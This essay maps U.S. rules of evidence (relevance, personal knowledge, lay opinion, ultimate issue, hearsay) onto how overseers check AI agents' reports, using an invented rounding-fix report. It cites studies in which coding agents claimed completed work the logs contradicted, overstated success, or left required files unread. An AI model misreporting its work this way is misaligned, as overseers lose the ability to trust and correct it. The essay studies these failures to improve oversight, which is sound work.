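# What rules of evidence can teach about structuring verifiable AI claims

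## What problem do rules of evidence solve, and do overseers of AI share it?

The law of evidence governs what information a court may use to settle a disputed question of fact. Courts need such rules because the people who decide a case were not there when it happened. A juror who did not see a collision or cannot test a drug sample must still reach a verdict based on what other people say, and some of those people are mistaken and a few are lying. People who supervise AI systems now face a similar problem. The system does a long piece of work and reports on it, and an *overseer*, which may be a person or another computer system, must decide without redoing the work whether to rely on the report. A *claim* is a single statement in the AI's output that the overseer can check, or rely on, separately from the rest.

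### How a trial divides the work

In a trial in the English tradition, which the United States and Australia share, people with different interests divide the work of finding out what happened. Each opposing party looks for witnesses and documents, presents the ones that help its case, and attacks the other side's. The *fact-finder*, either a jury or a judge sitting alone, decides which account to believe. When there is a jury, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides questions of fact. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Handbook for Trial Jurors* describes this division on its first page.

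United States federal courts follow a short code of evidence rules, and the states have their own codes. The Supreme Court sent a draft of the federal code to Congress in 1973, Congress amended it, and the result took effect in July 1975. Judges and lawyers on standing committees have proposed changes to it ever since. The current text, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), opens with a statement of purpose that includes "ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination".

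Under Rule 104, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear, and when justice requires it, the jury waits outside while the lawyers argue the point. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii tells jurors that such conferences serve "to avoid confusion and error". The party offering evidence, called its *proponent*, must show that it meets the rules, but the judge usually doesn't look for violations. Under Rule 103, the other side must object promptly and give a specific ground, or it loses the right to raise the issue on appeal, except for plain errors.

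An overseer reading one AI's report usually has neither of these protections. There is no opponent with a reason to object, and nobody has removed the parts likely to mislead beforehand. The overseer is more like a judge hearing a case without a jury, who has to look at evidence before deciding to ignore it.

### What gets in, and how much it counts

Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. This is a very low bar. Evidence E is relevant to a hypothesis H whenever P(E | H) differs from P(E | not H), however small the difference. A muddy boot is relevant to whether its owner crossed the field, even though many people who didn't cross it also have muddy boots.

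Rule 402 makes all relevant evidence admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. *Admissibility* is whether the fact-finder may consider the evidence. *Weight* is how much the evidence should count, which the fact-finder decides. Admitting evidence doesn't establish that it is true, and a party that has lost the argument over admissibility can still argue to the jury that the evidence is worthless.

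The exceptions take up much of the code, and many of them exist because fact-finders make predictable mistakes. Rule 404, for example, generally bars a prosecutor from proving that a defendant started a fight by showing that he is a violent man. The evidence is relevant, since violent men do start more fights, but jurors may give it far too much weight or convict him for being violent. Similar worries motivate the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements, and Rule 403, which gives judges a general power to exclude evidence likely to mislead.

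Other exceptions have little to do with accuracy. Rule 407 stops an injured visitor from using the owner's later repair of the stairs to prove negligence. The usual justification is that owners should not be discouraged from making repairs. Attorney-client privilege keeps out some of the best evidence there is. Anyone borrowing from evidence law for AI should want the rules that guard against error, and can mostly leave out those that protect repairs and confidences.

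The standard of proof sets how sure the fact-finder must be once the evidence is in. In most civil cases, the standard is a preponderance of the evidence. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof—Preponderance of the Evidence*, a model instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, this means the party with the burden must persuade jurors that its claim is "more probably true than not true". A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

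Judges ordinarily also apply the more-likely-than-not standard earlier, to facts that determine whether evidence is admissible, such as whether a witness has the qualifications he claims. Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts amendments, traces this practice in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* to the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *Bourjaily v. United States*. The committee now wants to write the standard into Rule 104 because leaving it unwritten had led many courts to treat the requirements for expert evidence as questions of weight for the jury, when the judge should have ruled on them first.

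An overseer need not use the civil threshold. Suppose a claim is true with probability p, wrongly relying on it does harm L, and wrongly refusing to rely on it does harm D. The expected harm is (1 − p)L from relying and pD from refusing, so relying is better when p is greater than L / (L + D). If the two harms are equal, this threshold is one half, which is the civil standard. If a bad software release would do nineteen times as much harm as a needless delay, the overseer should want to be 95 per cent sure.

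### The overseer's position

In some ways an overseer is worse off than a juror. The AI may know more about the matter than the overseer does (jurors have this trouble too, with expert witnesses). Its work may run to thousands of steps, more than anyone will read. And the report at the end may be the only part that the overseer ever sees. Here is an invented report of this sort, from an AI agent that a company has asked to find out why some customers paid too much:

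> I changed the rounding function. All 212 tests pass. The library's maintainers say the old function is unsafe. Rounding caused the overcharges. The fix is safe to deploy.

The sentences all sound equally confident, but checking them takes five quite different pieces of work. To check the change to the rounding function, the overseer can open the before-and-after record of the code, which takes a minute. To check the test result, the overseer has to rerun the tests and see whether the agent edited or deleted any of them on the way to 212. Rerunning the code won't help much with the sentence about the maintainers, because the overseer has to find out what they wrote, which version they meant, and whether they had any grounds for it.

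"Rounding caused the overcharges" is an inference. Someone could test it by recomputing the disputed bills with the old and new functions and checking whether the difference equals the overcharge, but even an exact match on those bills would leave room for a second fault elsewhere. No single record can establish "safe to deploy", because it depends on the other four sentences, on matters the agent left out, such as what else calls this function, and on how much risk the company is willing to bear.

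An overseer who accepts or rejects the report as a whole ignores these differences. The whole report is also less likely to be true than any one of its claims. If each of the five claims independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time.

### O'Keefe's proposal

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, compared evidence law with AI oversight in July 2020. He focused on *debate*, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Debate still has serious backers, including the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes how debate could support part of the argument that a very capable system is safe, and says that this would require good human input, among other things.

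O'Keefe reasoned that courtrooms are one of the few places where people argue for high stakes, before human judges, under rules meant to serve the truth. Parliaments and election campaigns also have high stakes, but they restrict debaters less and involve more showmanship. Because many of the exclusions in evidence law guard against known weaknesses of human fact-finders, he suggested that they amount to a list of arguments to watch for. He proposed that developers could train AI debaters not to make certain types of argument, or that a mediator could remove those arguments before the final judge sees them.

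Training and mediation would fail in different ways. Training adds no work at the moment of decision, but the overseer has to trust that it worked, and a reworded version of a barred argument may get through because nobody is assigned to spot it. A mediator is closer to what courts do. It has to recognise misleading arguments from a system that may be cleverer than it is, which is hard, and it can also wrongly cut something the judge needed. Courts have a partial remedy for wrongful cuts in Rule 103, which lets a party put the substance of excluded evidence on the record so that an appeal court can see what the jury missed. A mediator for AI debates would presumably need a similar log.

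The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, called the idea eminently sensible but cautioned that evidence law has specialised in arguments about guilt and innocence, and may not generalise to what people want from debate. In that form the worry is overstated, since the federal rules also govern civil cases, where juries hear about patents and defective machinery. A narrower version seems harder to dismiss. A trial typically looks back at one event and ends, whereas an overseer of AI often wants to know about the future, such as whether a system is safe to deploy, and will soon face nearly the same question from the same system again.

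A reader also asked O'Keefe why we should think the rules had evolved towards truth rather than something else that suits a legal system. He answered that truth is their stated aim and explains most of them, including the generous test of relevance, with privileges as the main exception. That is a fair account of the rules' purpose, but whether a given exclusion makes fact-finders more accurate is an empirical question that the intentions behind the rules in 1975 do not settle.

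O'Keefe's two proposals also assume a debate, with an opponent and a judge. Much everyday oversight is more like the rounding report, with one system and one reader. In those cases, the useful rules to borrow may be those on what form a claim must take before anyone relies on it.

### What changes when the witness is an AI

A person who sees a car accident gradually forgets it, and a court cannot return them to the state they were in that day. Lawyers also rarely have much evidence of how often a particular witness misjudges a car's speed. An overseer with access to the AI can run it again from the same starting point, put the same question to separate copies, or give it thousands of problems with known answers and measure its *error rate*, the share it gets wrong.

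This undercuts some of the reasons for the rules. Courts distrust character evidence partly because a juror will infer too much from one or two old misdeeds. Ten thousand scored test runs are closer to the evidence of habit that Rule 406 allows. But copies of one model share its training and therefore its blind spots, so five copies that agree may be no better than one witness who repeats himself. The tests also have to resemble the job at hand, and a rerun is possible only if somebody kept the necessary records.

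Another difference is that a human witness who lies under oath can go to prison, while no court can prosecute a model for perjury. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but it is unclear whether the prospect of either has any deterrent effect. A format for AI claims therefore gains little from including a declaration of honesty. It has to rely on what the overseer can inspect, and on the people and companies who put the system forward, whom courts can still hold responsible.

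The federal rule-makers face a related problem. Furman reports their concerns that AI output offered in court may be unreliable for reasons buried in the program and hard to detect, and that lawyers cannot cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer can question a chatbot, but its answers may not reveal how it reached the earlier one. The draft rule would ordinarily require a human expert to explain the system, but in exceptional cases would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised draft out for comment yet, and later that year Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as edging towards shelving the project.

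The difference between an AI and a witness that should most worry overseers is that their own approval may have shaped how the AI reports. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. Raters reward answers that look right to them. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said it is well documented that this can create an incentive to mislead the evaluator. Paid expert witnesses also want to please, but their way of speaking has not been adjusted over many thousands of rounds towards whatever the judge tends to believe.

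Suppose a model reports "All 212 tests pass", and the overseer's initial odds that they do are 4 to 1. If the model writes this after 99 per cent of passing runs and 5 per cent of failing ones, the report raises the odds to about 79 to 1. Now suppose training on approval raises the second figure to 50 per cent, because raters liked good news and seldom checked it. The same report then raises the odds only to about 8 to 1. If both figures are 99 per cent, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the report no longer meets the definition of relevant evidence, even though it sounds as assured as before.

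(These figures are invented, and for a real model somebody would have to measure them.)

Debate has the same exposure by design. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a scheme in which a debater gets a small reward when the human judge reports 75 per cent confidence in its side, so the debaters are in effect training to win. As a safeguard, debaters should back factual claims with something the judge can examine, such as a scientific paper or code the judge can run. For the rounding report, the equivalent would be a test log from a machine that the agent could not write to.

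## How do courts separate fact from opinion, and can an AI report be split the same way?

In a federal court, a witness may testify only to matters of which she has personal knowledge, and someone must first show how she came to know them. The drafters' note to *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* in the Federal Rules of Evidence explains that she must have had a chance to observe the fact and must have actually observed it. A neighbour who was at home during the collision but watching television meets only the first condition. The requirement is easy to meet, because the witness's own word ("I was at the bus stop, facing the junction") is enough if a reasonable jury could believe it. Expert witnesses are exempt because they may form opinions from data that other people gathered.

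AI agents sometimes break this rule. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had done. The log contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. Six of the nine were about newly built agents, and four of those six vouched for code that never ran in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its repair program produced the required output in both development cases, but it had only run versions that differed from the file it delivered. The log contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent acknowledged failure or partial completion.

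### "He looked drunk"

Courts once tried to limit ordinary witnesses to facts and leave every inference to the jury. Hawaii's courts used to admit a non-expert's opinion only out of "strict necessity", according to the *Rule 701 Commentary* in the Hawaii Rules of Evidence. Until 1996, Tennessee excluded such opinions whenever the witness could have given facts instead, according to *Rule 701* of the Tennessee Rules of Evidence.

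This approach breaks down on sentences like "He looked drunk". A lawyer can press the witness for facts, such as swaying and slurred speech. But "slurred" is also a judgement, which the witness reached by comparing the man's speech with the way sober people talk. If she tries to avoid that judgement too, she will end up describing vowel sounds. People also recognise drunkenness from more cues than they can list, so jurors who hear only the list may know less than jurors who hear the conclusion. The federal drafters decided that necessity was too elusive a standard for judges to apply, and asked instead whether the opinion helps.

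Under Rule 701, a non-expert's opinion must be rationally based on what she perceived and must help the jury understand her testimony or decide a disputed fact. A 2000 amendment added that the opinion must not draw on specialised knowledge. According to the committee's note to *Rule 701* in the Federal Rules of Evidence, lawyers could otherwise present an expert "in lay witness clothing" and avoid the reliability tests of Rule 702.

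In 2011 the committee removed the word "inference" from the rules on opinion. Its note to *Rule 704. Opinion on an Ultimate Issue* explains that "opinion" already covers inferences and that courts had not based decisions on any difference between the two. Using one term is workable at trial because lawyers can ask a witness what led her to her opinion. But someone reading an agent's finished report often has only the sentence, so it is better to keep observation and inference separate.

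Rule 704 covers opinions on the "ultimate issue," the very question the jury has to decide. Courts in older cases banned these opinions. The committee's note to *Rule 704* (2010) records that the federal rules "specifically abolished" the ban, and *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony*, a commentary in a psychiatry and law journal, quotes the committee's complaint that the ban was unduly restrictive. *Ultimate Issue Rule*, a treatise chapter, gives the example of a chemist in a drug trial who testifies, "This powder is cocaine." That opinion settles an element of the crime, and the jury needs to hear it.

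The opinion must still help the jury. Oregon adopted the same rule in 1981, and the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Rule 704. Opinion on ultimate issue* lists decisions under it in which judges refused to let a witness say whether the defendants were negligent or tell the jury what legal conclusion to reach. Such testimony only tells jurors how to vote, while the chemist's gives them something they could not have worked out for themselves.

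Congress restored part of the ban in 1984. In a criminal case, an expert may not state whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires. The rule has proved awkward to apply. The psychiatry commentary describes a hypothetical case about a mother who killed her child in the belief that it was the devil. A psychiatrist said that his job was to report that she had truly mistaken the victim's identity. Senator Arlen Specter asked if that finding didn't already settle whether she had intended to kill her child. A format for AI reports that only banned the word "safe" would have the same difficulty, because an agent could write "no remaining problems" and the reader would still infer "safe".

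### "In my opinion Jones is a liar"

Defamation law has needed a sharper line than the evidence rules, because for some years a newspaper could escape liability entirely if a court classed its words as opinion. Bertell Ollman, a Marxist political scientist, sued two columnists who had quoted an unnamed colleague as saying that he had "no status within the profession". In the D.C. Circuit's *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him. Judge Kenneth Starr's opinion, which MTSU's *Ollman v. Evans* summarises, weighed four factors:

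1. the ordinary meaning of the words
2. how far anyone could verify the statement
3. the context in which it appeared
4. the broader social setting, such as the conventions of a newspaper column

When the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in *Ollman v. Evans*, Justice William Rehnquist objected that the remark was far more than mere opinion. Other courts adopted Starr's four-factor test, including the Eighth Circuit in *Janklow v. Newsweek* (1986), which stressed that no single factor could decide a case. That left judges free to reach almost any answer, as a dispute about high school wrestling soon showed.

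In 1974, a brawl at a match in Ohio put four wrestlers in hospital. The home team's coach, Michael Milkovich, testified about it at an athletics hearing and in court, where the judge overturned his team's suspension. The next day a local sports columnist wrote that anyone at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich and the school superintendent had lied under oath. Both men sued. In 1984 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the column stated facts, but in 1986, in the superintendent's case, it held that the column was opinion. It conceded that the wording and verifiability pointed to fact, but gave more weight to the caption "TD Says" and to the column's place on the sports page, which it called "a traditional haven for cajoling, invective, and hyperbole".

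The U.S. Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), which Rehnquist wrote, refused to create a separate constitutional protection for opinion. The main question became whether a statement is provable as false. "In my opinion Mayor Jones is a liar" is, since somebody can compare what Jones said with what happened. A sentence deploring the mayor's "abysmal ignorance" in accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin is not. The Court quoted an earlier judge's remark that libel law would collapse if a writer could escape it by adding "I think". (The D.C. Courts have since noted that the ruling discarded Starr's multi-factor test but left alone what *Ollman* had to say about opinion columns.)

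In a footnote, the Court pointed out that "I think Jones lied" can be false in two ways: the speaker may not think so, or Jones may not have lied. Defamation cases ordinarily depend on whether Jones lied, and overseers should usually focus on the underlying fact too. If an agent writes "I think all 212 tests pass", the hedge may lower the overseer's confidence, but the overseer should still check the test log. It is much harder to determine whether the model in some sense holds the belief, and the overseer mostly doesn't need to know.

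The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1977 summary of American case law, adds a distinction that is more useful for inferences, between opinions whose factual basis the speaker discloses and opinions that imply undisclosed facts. It illustrates this with two versions of a letter about a neighbour. If the writer says only "I think he must be an alcoholic", the reader will suppose that he knows more than he has said. If the writer explains that he has seen the man only twice, in a deck chair with a drink in his hand, the reader can see how silly the inference is. Under the Restatement, only the first version can be defamatory. *Milkovich* is stricter, because an opinion with a stated basis may still imply a falsehood if the stated facts are wrong or incomplete, or if the speaker has misjudged them.

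An overseer should always prefer the second letter, and should still check the facts in it. Defamation courts leave unprovable statements unpunished to protect public debate. A company deciding whether to release software doesn't have that reason to be lenient, so it can ignore an unprovable assurance.

### Cutting a text into claims

Software that checks long AI answers does a similar kind of sorting, and it starts by splitting up the text. The method goes back to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. A language model first rewrites each sentence as short statements that each contain one piece of information. A search tool then fetches passages from a reference source for each statement, and a model decides whether the passages support it. The score is the fraction of statements that are supported, so a biography with 34 supported statements out of 40 gets 0.85. Min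 and colleagues used Wikipedia as the reference for biographies written by ChatGPT.

That score rewards saying little, since an answer with three safe statements gets full marks. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes how later systems set a target number of facts and marked down answers that fell short. Someone has to choose that target, which depends on how much the reader wanted to know.

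Splitting an AI's answer into separate claims works well, at least on encyclopaedic text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers and found one that misstated the original. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense on their own, typically because a "he" or "it" had nothing to refer to.

Deciding how small the pieces should be is harder. Liu and colleagues take the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". If it is split too finely, one piece reads "France has a population of 64.5 million", and a checker who sees neither the date nor the exclusion may compare it with the wrong figure. But if the whole sentence is scored as one claim, a wrong year makes all of it count as wrong. Their system stores a core statement with separate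 qualifiers attached, and scores each part. A core with m qualifiers counts as m + 1 units, so the France sentence counts as three, and a wrong year makes only one of them wrong.

On 157 biographies, this approach came slightly closer to human scores than two rival systems did. With one model, its average error was 0.082, against 0.085 and 0.090 for the rivals. The choice of unit therefore seems to make little difference for simple biographical facts.

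Accuracy can fall sharply when a model checks a claim piece by piece. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, made small open models sort each claim into fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) and look for evidence slot by slot. On a standard set of short factual claims, one model's accuracy fell from 88.7 to 61.1 per cent. When the model then compared the evidence it had found with the full claim, accuracy rose to 78.7 per cent. Across the ten cases in which slots had lowered accuracy, this extra step recovered 53.2 per cent of the loss. Larger models might lose less, but the cause isn't specific to small ones, because a single slot contains too little information to be judged properly.

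Dey and Collomosse also describe "patchwork" support, in which each part of a claim has evidence behind it but the whole does not. Suppose one log shows 212 tests passing and another shows the new rounding function in place, but the logs come from two different copies of the code. Each log supports its part of the claim, even though the new function was never tested. Checking claims whole can lead to the opposite mistake. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models repeatedly marked many-part claims as supported when the evidence covered only some of the parts.

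### Checking an agent against its own log

Unlike a biography, an agent's work report needs to be checked against the record of what the agent did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared each claim in 435 reports from real programming sessions with the record up to that point. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or it went identifiably beyond what the record established. By that standard, 37 per cent of the reports contained at least one unfaithful claim.

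They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Some claims misreported observations or credited evidence to the wrong source, and others gave faulty technical explanations, but 69 per cent overstated the success of the task. In one session, the agent added code to set up a database and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The agent had made the edit, but the new code discarded every instruction that began with a comment. All of the instructions began with one, so none of them ran. An overseer who checked only whether the agent had made the edit would have approved the report.

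Yang and colleagues then built a detector on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and gave it their categories as a guide. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with about 80 for the same model when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. So a list of the usual kinds of overstatement helps even a strong model a good deal. The figures depend on human labels that one researcher assigned and another verified.

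*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) comes closer to what Rules 602 and 701 do, by labelling each claim by how the agent could know it. The labels, which Basu adapted from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, include direct observation, inference, outside testimony and absence ("I found no such emails"). Whenever the agent uses a tool, the surrounding software writes a signed record that the model can't forge. A claimed observation must match one of these records, but for an inference the checker confirms only that the premises are there.

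In 1,200 invented scenarios with planted errors, the system caught 94.2 per cent of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6 per cent of wrong counts. It did worst on invented sources, at 78.4 per cent, because it has to fetch the cited pages again, which can fail. Inferences passed off as observations were also a weak spot, at 82.3 per cent, because the system relies partly on the model to label its own claims, and a dishonest model could label every guess an observation. Basu's headline rate of 91 per cent is hard to reconcile with the rates for the six error types, which are equally common and average 87 per cent. Readers may also trust labels too much. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a specification for attaching labels to AI output, states that its labels do not independently establish factual correctness.

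### Can models keep a belief apart from a fact?

If an AI splits the report, it has to keep track of who made each claim. "The maintainers say the function is unsafe" and "the function is unsafe" need different checks, and a careless split could turn the first into the second.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a test of this ability. The test uses 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history and medicine, half true and half altered to be false, and puts each through 13 tasks. Some tasks are about whether the sentence is true. Others are about a speaker, as in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the answer is yes whether or not X is true.

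The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models were about 91 per cent accurate at telling true sentences from false ones, but were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, reports that GPT-4o's score fell from 98.2 per cent on true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. James Zou, the senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains and then asks what he believes, it explains that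 this is a myth.

The models did far better with other people's beliefs. For sentences such as "Mary believes that X", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent when X was false. This result is reassuring, and it is the more relevant one for the sentence about the maintainers. The models had more trouble with knowledge. Nobody can know something false, but most models rarely pointed out the contradiction when a question said that someone did.

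Later work suggests that models struggle with first-person beliefs mainly because they misunderstand the task. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tried 18 phrasings on ten newer open models. The accuracy gap between true and false beliefs ran from 50 points for "I vaguely remember" to minus 14 for "I seriously doubt", and was 28 for "I believe". Many models were checking whether the belief was true when the question was about the speaker. An instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent for phrases such as "I think", and an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2. They tested no closed frontier models, and neither team used work reports. Still, a checker can easily separate the two questions by asking in one step who asserted the claim and in another whether it is true.

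### The rounding report in pieces

In each sentence of the rounding report, the overseer can separate what the agent could have observed from what the wording adds.

| Sentence | What the agent could have observed | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| I changed the rounding function. | Its own edit to a file | That the disputed bills pass through this function |
| All 212 tests pass. | The output of one test run | That the result holds for the code as delivered, and that the run skipped nothing |
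| The library's maintainers say the old function is unsafe. | Text on a page | That the maintainers wrote it, and about this version |
| Rounding caused the overcharges. | Old and new amounts on recomputed bills | That rounding, and nothing else, made the difference |
| The fix is safe to deploy. | Whatever checks it ran | A judgement about the risk that remains |

Even the first two sentences go a little past observation. "The" rounding function suggests there is only one. "Pass" is in the present tense, but the agent saw the tests pass at a particular moment and may have edited the code since, as GPT-5.6 Sol evidently had. Stricter wording would give the code version, the time of the run, and the number of tests passed, failed and skipped. The third sentence is second-hand, and courts have separate rules for that.

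"Rounding caused the overcharges" is difficult to split into simple facts without losing the causal claim. A splitter might produce "there was a rounding error" and "there were overcharges", which could both be true even if the rounding didn't cause the overcharges. *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for checking news, tries to avoid this loss by having its splitter also record the logical and causal links between the pieces, so the overseer at least knows there is a link to check.

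An observation can't settle a claim if the agent could have observed the same thing whether the claim was true or false. *Knowledization* (2026) states this precisely. Let O(s) be what the agent would observe if the world were in state s. The observation can settle a claim only if the claim has the same truth value in any two states s and t for which O(s) = O(t).

Suppose the agent recomputed the disputed bills with its new code and every overcharge vanished, but its edit had changed the rounding and also moved the discount ahead of the tax. The overcharges could have come from either the rounding or the order of discount and tax, and the recomputed bills don't show which. To test the rounding alone, the agent needs to take the old code, replace only the rounding step, and run the bills again.

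If that run corrects 940 of the 1,000 disputed bills, the agent can write: "Replacing only the rounding step removes the overcharge on 940 of the 1,000 disputed bills. I have not explained the other 60." Like the Restatement's second letter, this states the basis for its conclusion. The original sentence could also be proved false, by one overcharged bill that involved no rounding, so "I think rounding caused the overcharges" would have needed the same experiment. In court the inference would probably count as expert opinion, because it draws on specialised knowledge of software.

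"The fix is safe to deploy" is the agent's opinion on the ultimate issue. It resembles the witness's statement that the defendants were negligent. The company could make it more like the chemist's evidence by first defining "safe", for instance as changing no bill in last month's records by more than a cent, except bills already in dispute. The agent could then report whether that condition held, leaving the company to decide whether the condition is strict enough.

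### What the pieces leave out

Separating fact from opinion only helps with what a report contains, and agents leave a great deal out. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' summaries with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions and found that a summary mentioned about one action in eleven. A reader with only the summary could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Most of the omissions are harmless, since readers don't want to hear about every file the agent opened. But summaries were no fuller in sessions where a human later had to correct the work, so readers can't use a summary's length to tell whether the work needs correcting.

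Omissions from an agent's report can mislead. In the scenarios of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files and left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Some reports claimed a complete review, which a checker can refute from the log. Others didn't mention the unread files, and a claim-by-claim check can't catch this because there is no claim about those files to test. The overseer can list the required files beforehand and ask for one sentence on each, so that the agent has to either disclose the gap or write something that the log contradicts.

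## When is a claim second-hand, and why do courts distrust it?

Unlike in the rest of the rounding report, the agent is passing on somebody else's claim when it writes, "The library's maintainers say the old function is unsafe." Courts meet the same problem when a witness testifies, "The mechanic told me the brakes were gone." She has personal knowledge of what the mechanic said, but not of the brakes' condition. If a lawyer uses her testimony to prove that the brakes had failed, the jurors have to rely on the mechanic, whom they can't see and nobody can question.

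*Hearsay* is a statement that someone, called the *declarant*, made outside the hearing and that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Under Rule 801 (United States Code, 2013), a statement can be speech, writing, or conduct that the person meant as an assertion, such as pointing at a suspect. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless an exception applies.

The same words can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another. In *Emich Motors v. General Motors* (1950), a case the drafters cite in their notes, General Motors had cancelled a car dealer's franchise. The dealer said General Motors was punishing it for refusing to finance its sales through an affiliated company. General Motors produced letters of complaint from customers to show that it had a different reason. The letters weren't hearsay for that purpose, because they could explain the decision even if every complaint was mistaken.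 They would have been hearsay if General Motors had offered them to prove that the dealer had treated its customers badly.

An agent's report can also use a source in both ways. "I looked at the rounding function first because the maintainers had warned about it" only explains where the agent searched, so it can be true even if the warning was wrong. "The function is unsafe, according to the maintainers" depends on the warning being right.

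### From the statement to the fact

In *Triangulating Hearsay*, Tribe (1974) drew the reasoning behind hearsay as a triangle. It starts at one corner with what the declarant said or did, goes up to what the declarant believed, and comes down to the fact itself. Ambiguity or insincerity can cause errors on the way up, as can faulty memory or perception on the way down.

The mechanic's remark could fail in all four ways. "Gone" might mean worn out or missing. He might want to sell a repair, be thinking of a different car, or have misread the gauge. A witness in court can also fail in these ways, but she testifies under oath, in front of the jurors, and the other side can question her. The federal rules' drafters emphasized the questioning most, although they called faith in it a "belief, or perhaps hope".

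Tribe's best example is an action. In 1971 James Schlesinger, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site of a nuclear test at Amchitka, in Alaska. Someone might offer the trip as evidence that the test was reasonably safe. The trip is evidence of that only through Schlesinger's opinion, even though it looks like circumstantial evidence. He was apparently trying to calm the public, so he may have been less confident than he seemed, or he may have been confident but wrong.

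(The federal rule is narrower than Tribe's account. It treats conduct as a statement only if the person intended an assertion, and whoever claims that he did has to show it.)

An AI agent that merges its own code into the main version is in a similar position. The merge comes from the same judgement as the sentence in the report, so an overseer shouldn't count the merge as extra evidence that the code is safe.

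In a footnote, Tribe considers the behaviourist objection that we could ignore the declarant's beliefs and count how often such statements turn out to be true. He answers that jurors will think about the declarant's mind anyway, and that the count may depend on things like eyesight and honesty. The objection makes little practical difference for a human declarant, because nobody has the count. But an overseer who has measured a model's error rate can judge how likely its report is to be true without deciding what the model believes. The error rate doesn't help much with the maintainers, because it measures how well the model copies from their web pages, and the overseer also needs to know how often the maintainers are right.

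### Why some second-hand statements get in

Much hearsay is good evidence, and sometimes there is nothing better. When the drafters wrote the federal rules, no one proposed excluding all of it. The drafters considered admitting all hearsay or letting judges weigh each statement individually. They rejected the second option partly because it would give judges too much discretion and make their rulings hard to predict. They kept the traditional approach, a general ban with a long list of exceptions for circumstances that seem to make a statement trustworthy.

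Most of the exceptions reduce one or two of Tribe's four dangers and leave the others alone.

| Exception | Why the statement may be reliable | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Excited utterance ("He ran the light!") | The speaker had no time to invent or forget | Shock can make people worse observers |
| Statement to a doctor | Patients want the right treatment | They may be wrong about what is causing the pain |
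| Business record | Someone with knowledge supplied the facts at about the time, as a matter of routine | The routine may contain a standing error |
| Testimony from an earlier hearing | The other side had a chance to question the witness | The jurors never see the witness |

The drafters recorded in their notes critics' complaints that this scheme was bulky and did a poor job of separating good hearsay from bad. The list could still be useful to an overseer, because a company that decides in advance which kinds of second-hand claim it will rely on can tell its agents what to attach. An overseer who judges each claim individually can be more flexible, but the agent then has to guess what proof the overseer will ask for.

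Few of the hearsay exceptions would suit statements made by an AI. The Haub Advocacy Blog, which a law school runs, points out that most of them assume a human speaker. The exception for excited utterances, for example, requires a speaker who was startled, and AI systems don't get startled. The business-record exception seems to transfer best. It depends on timing and routine, so it would suit a log that a test server writes automatically during each run, but not a summary that the agent writes three hours later.

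### Chains and originals

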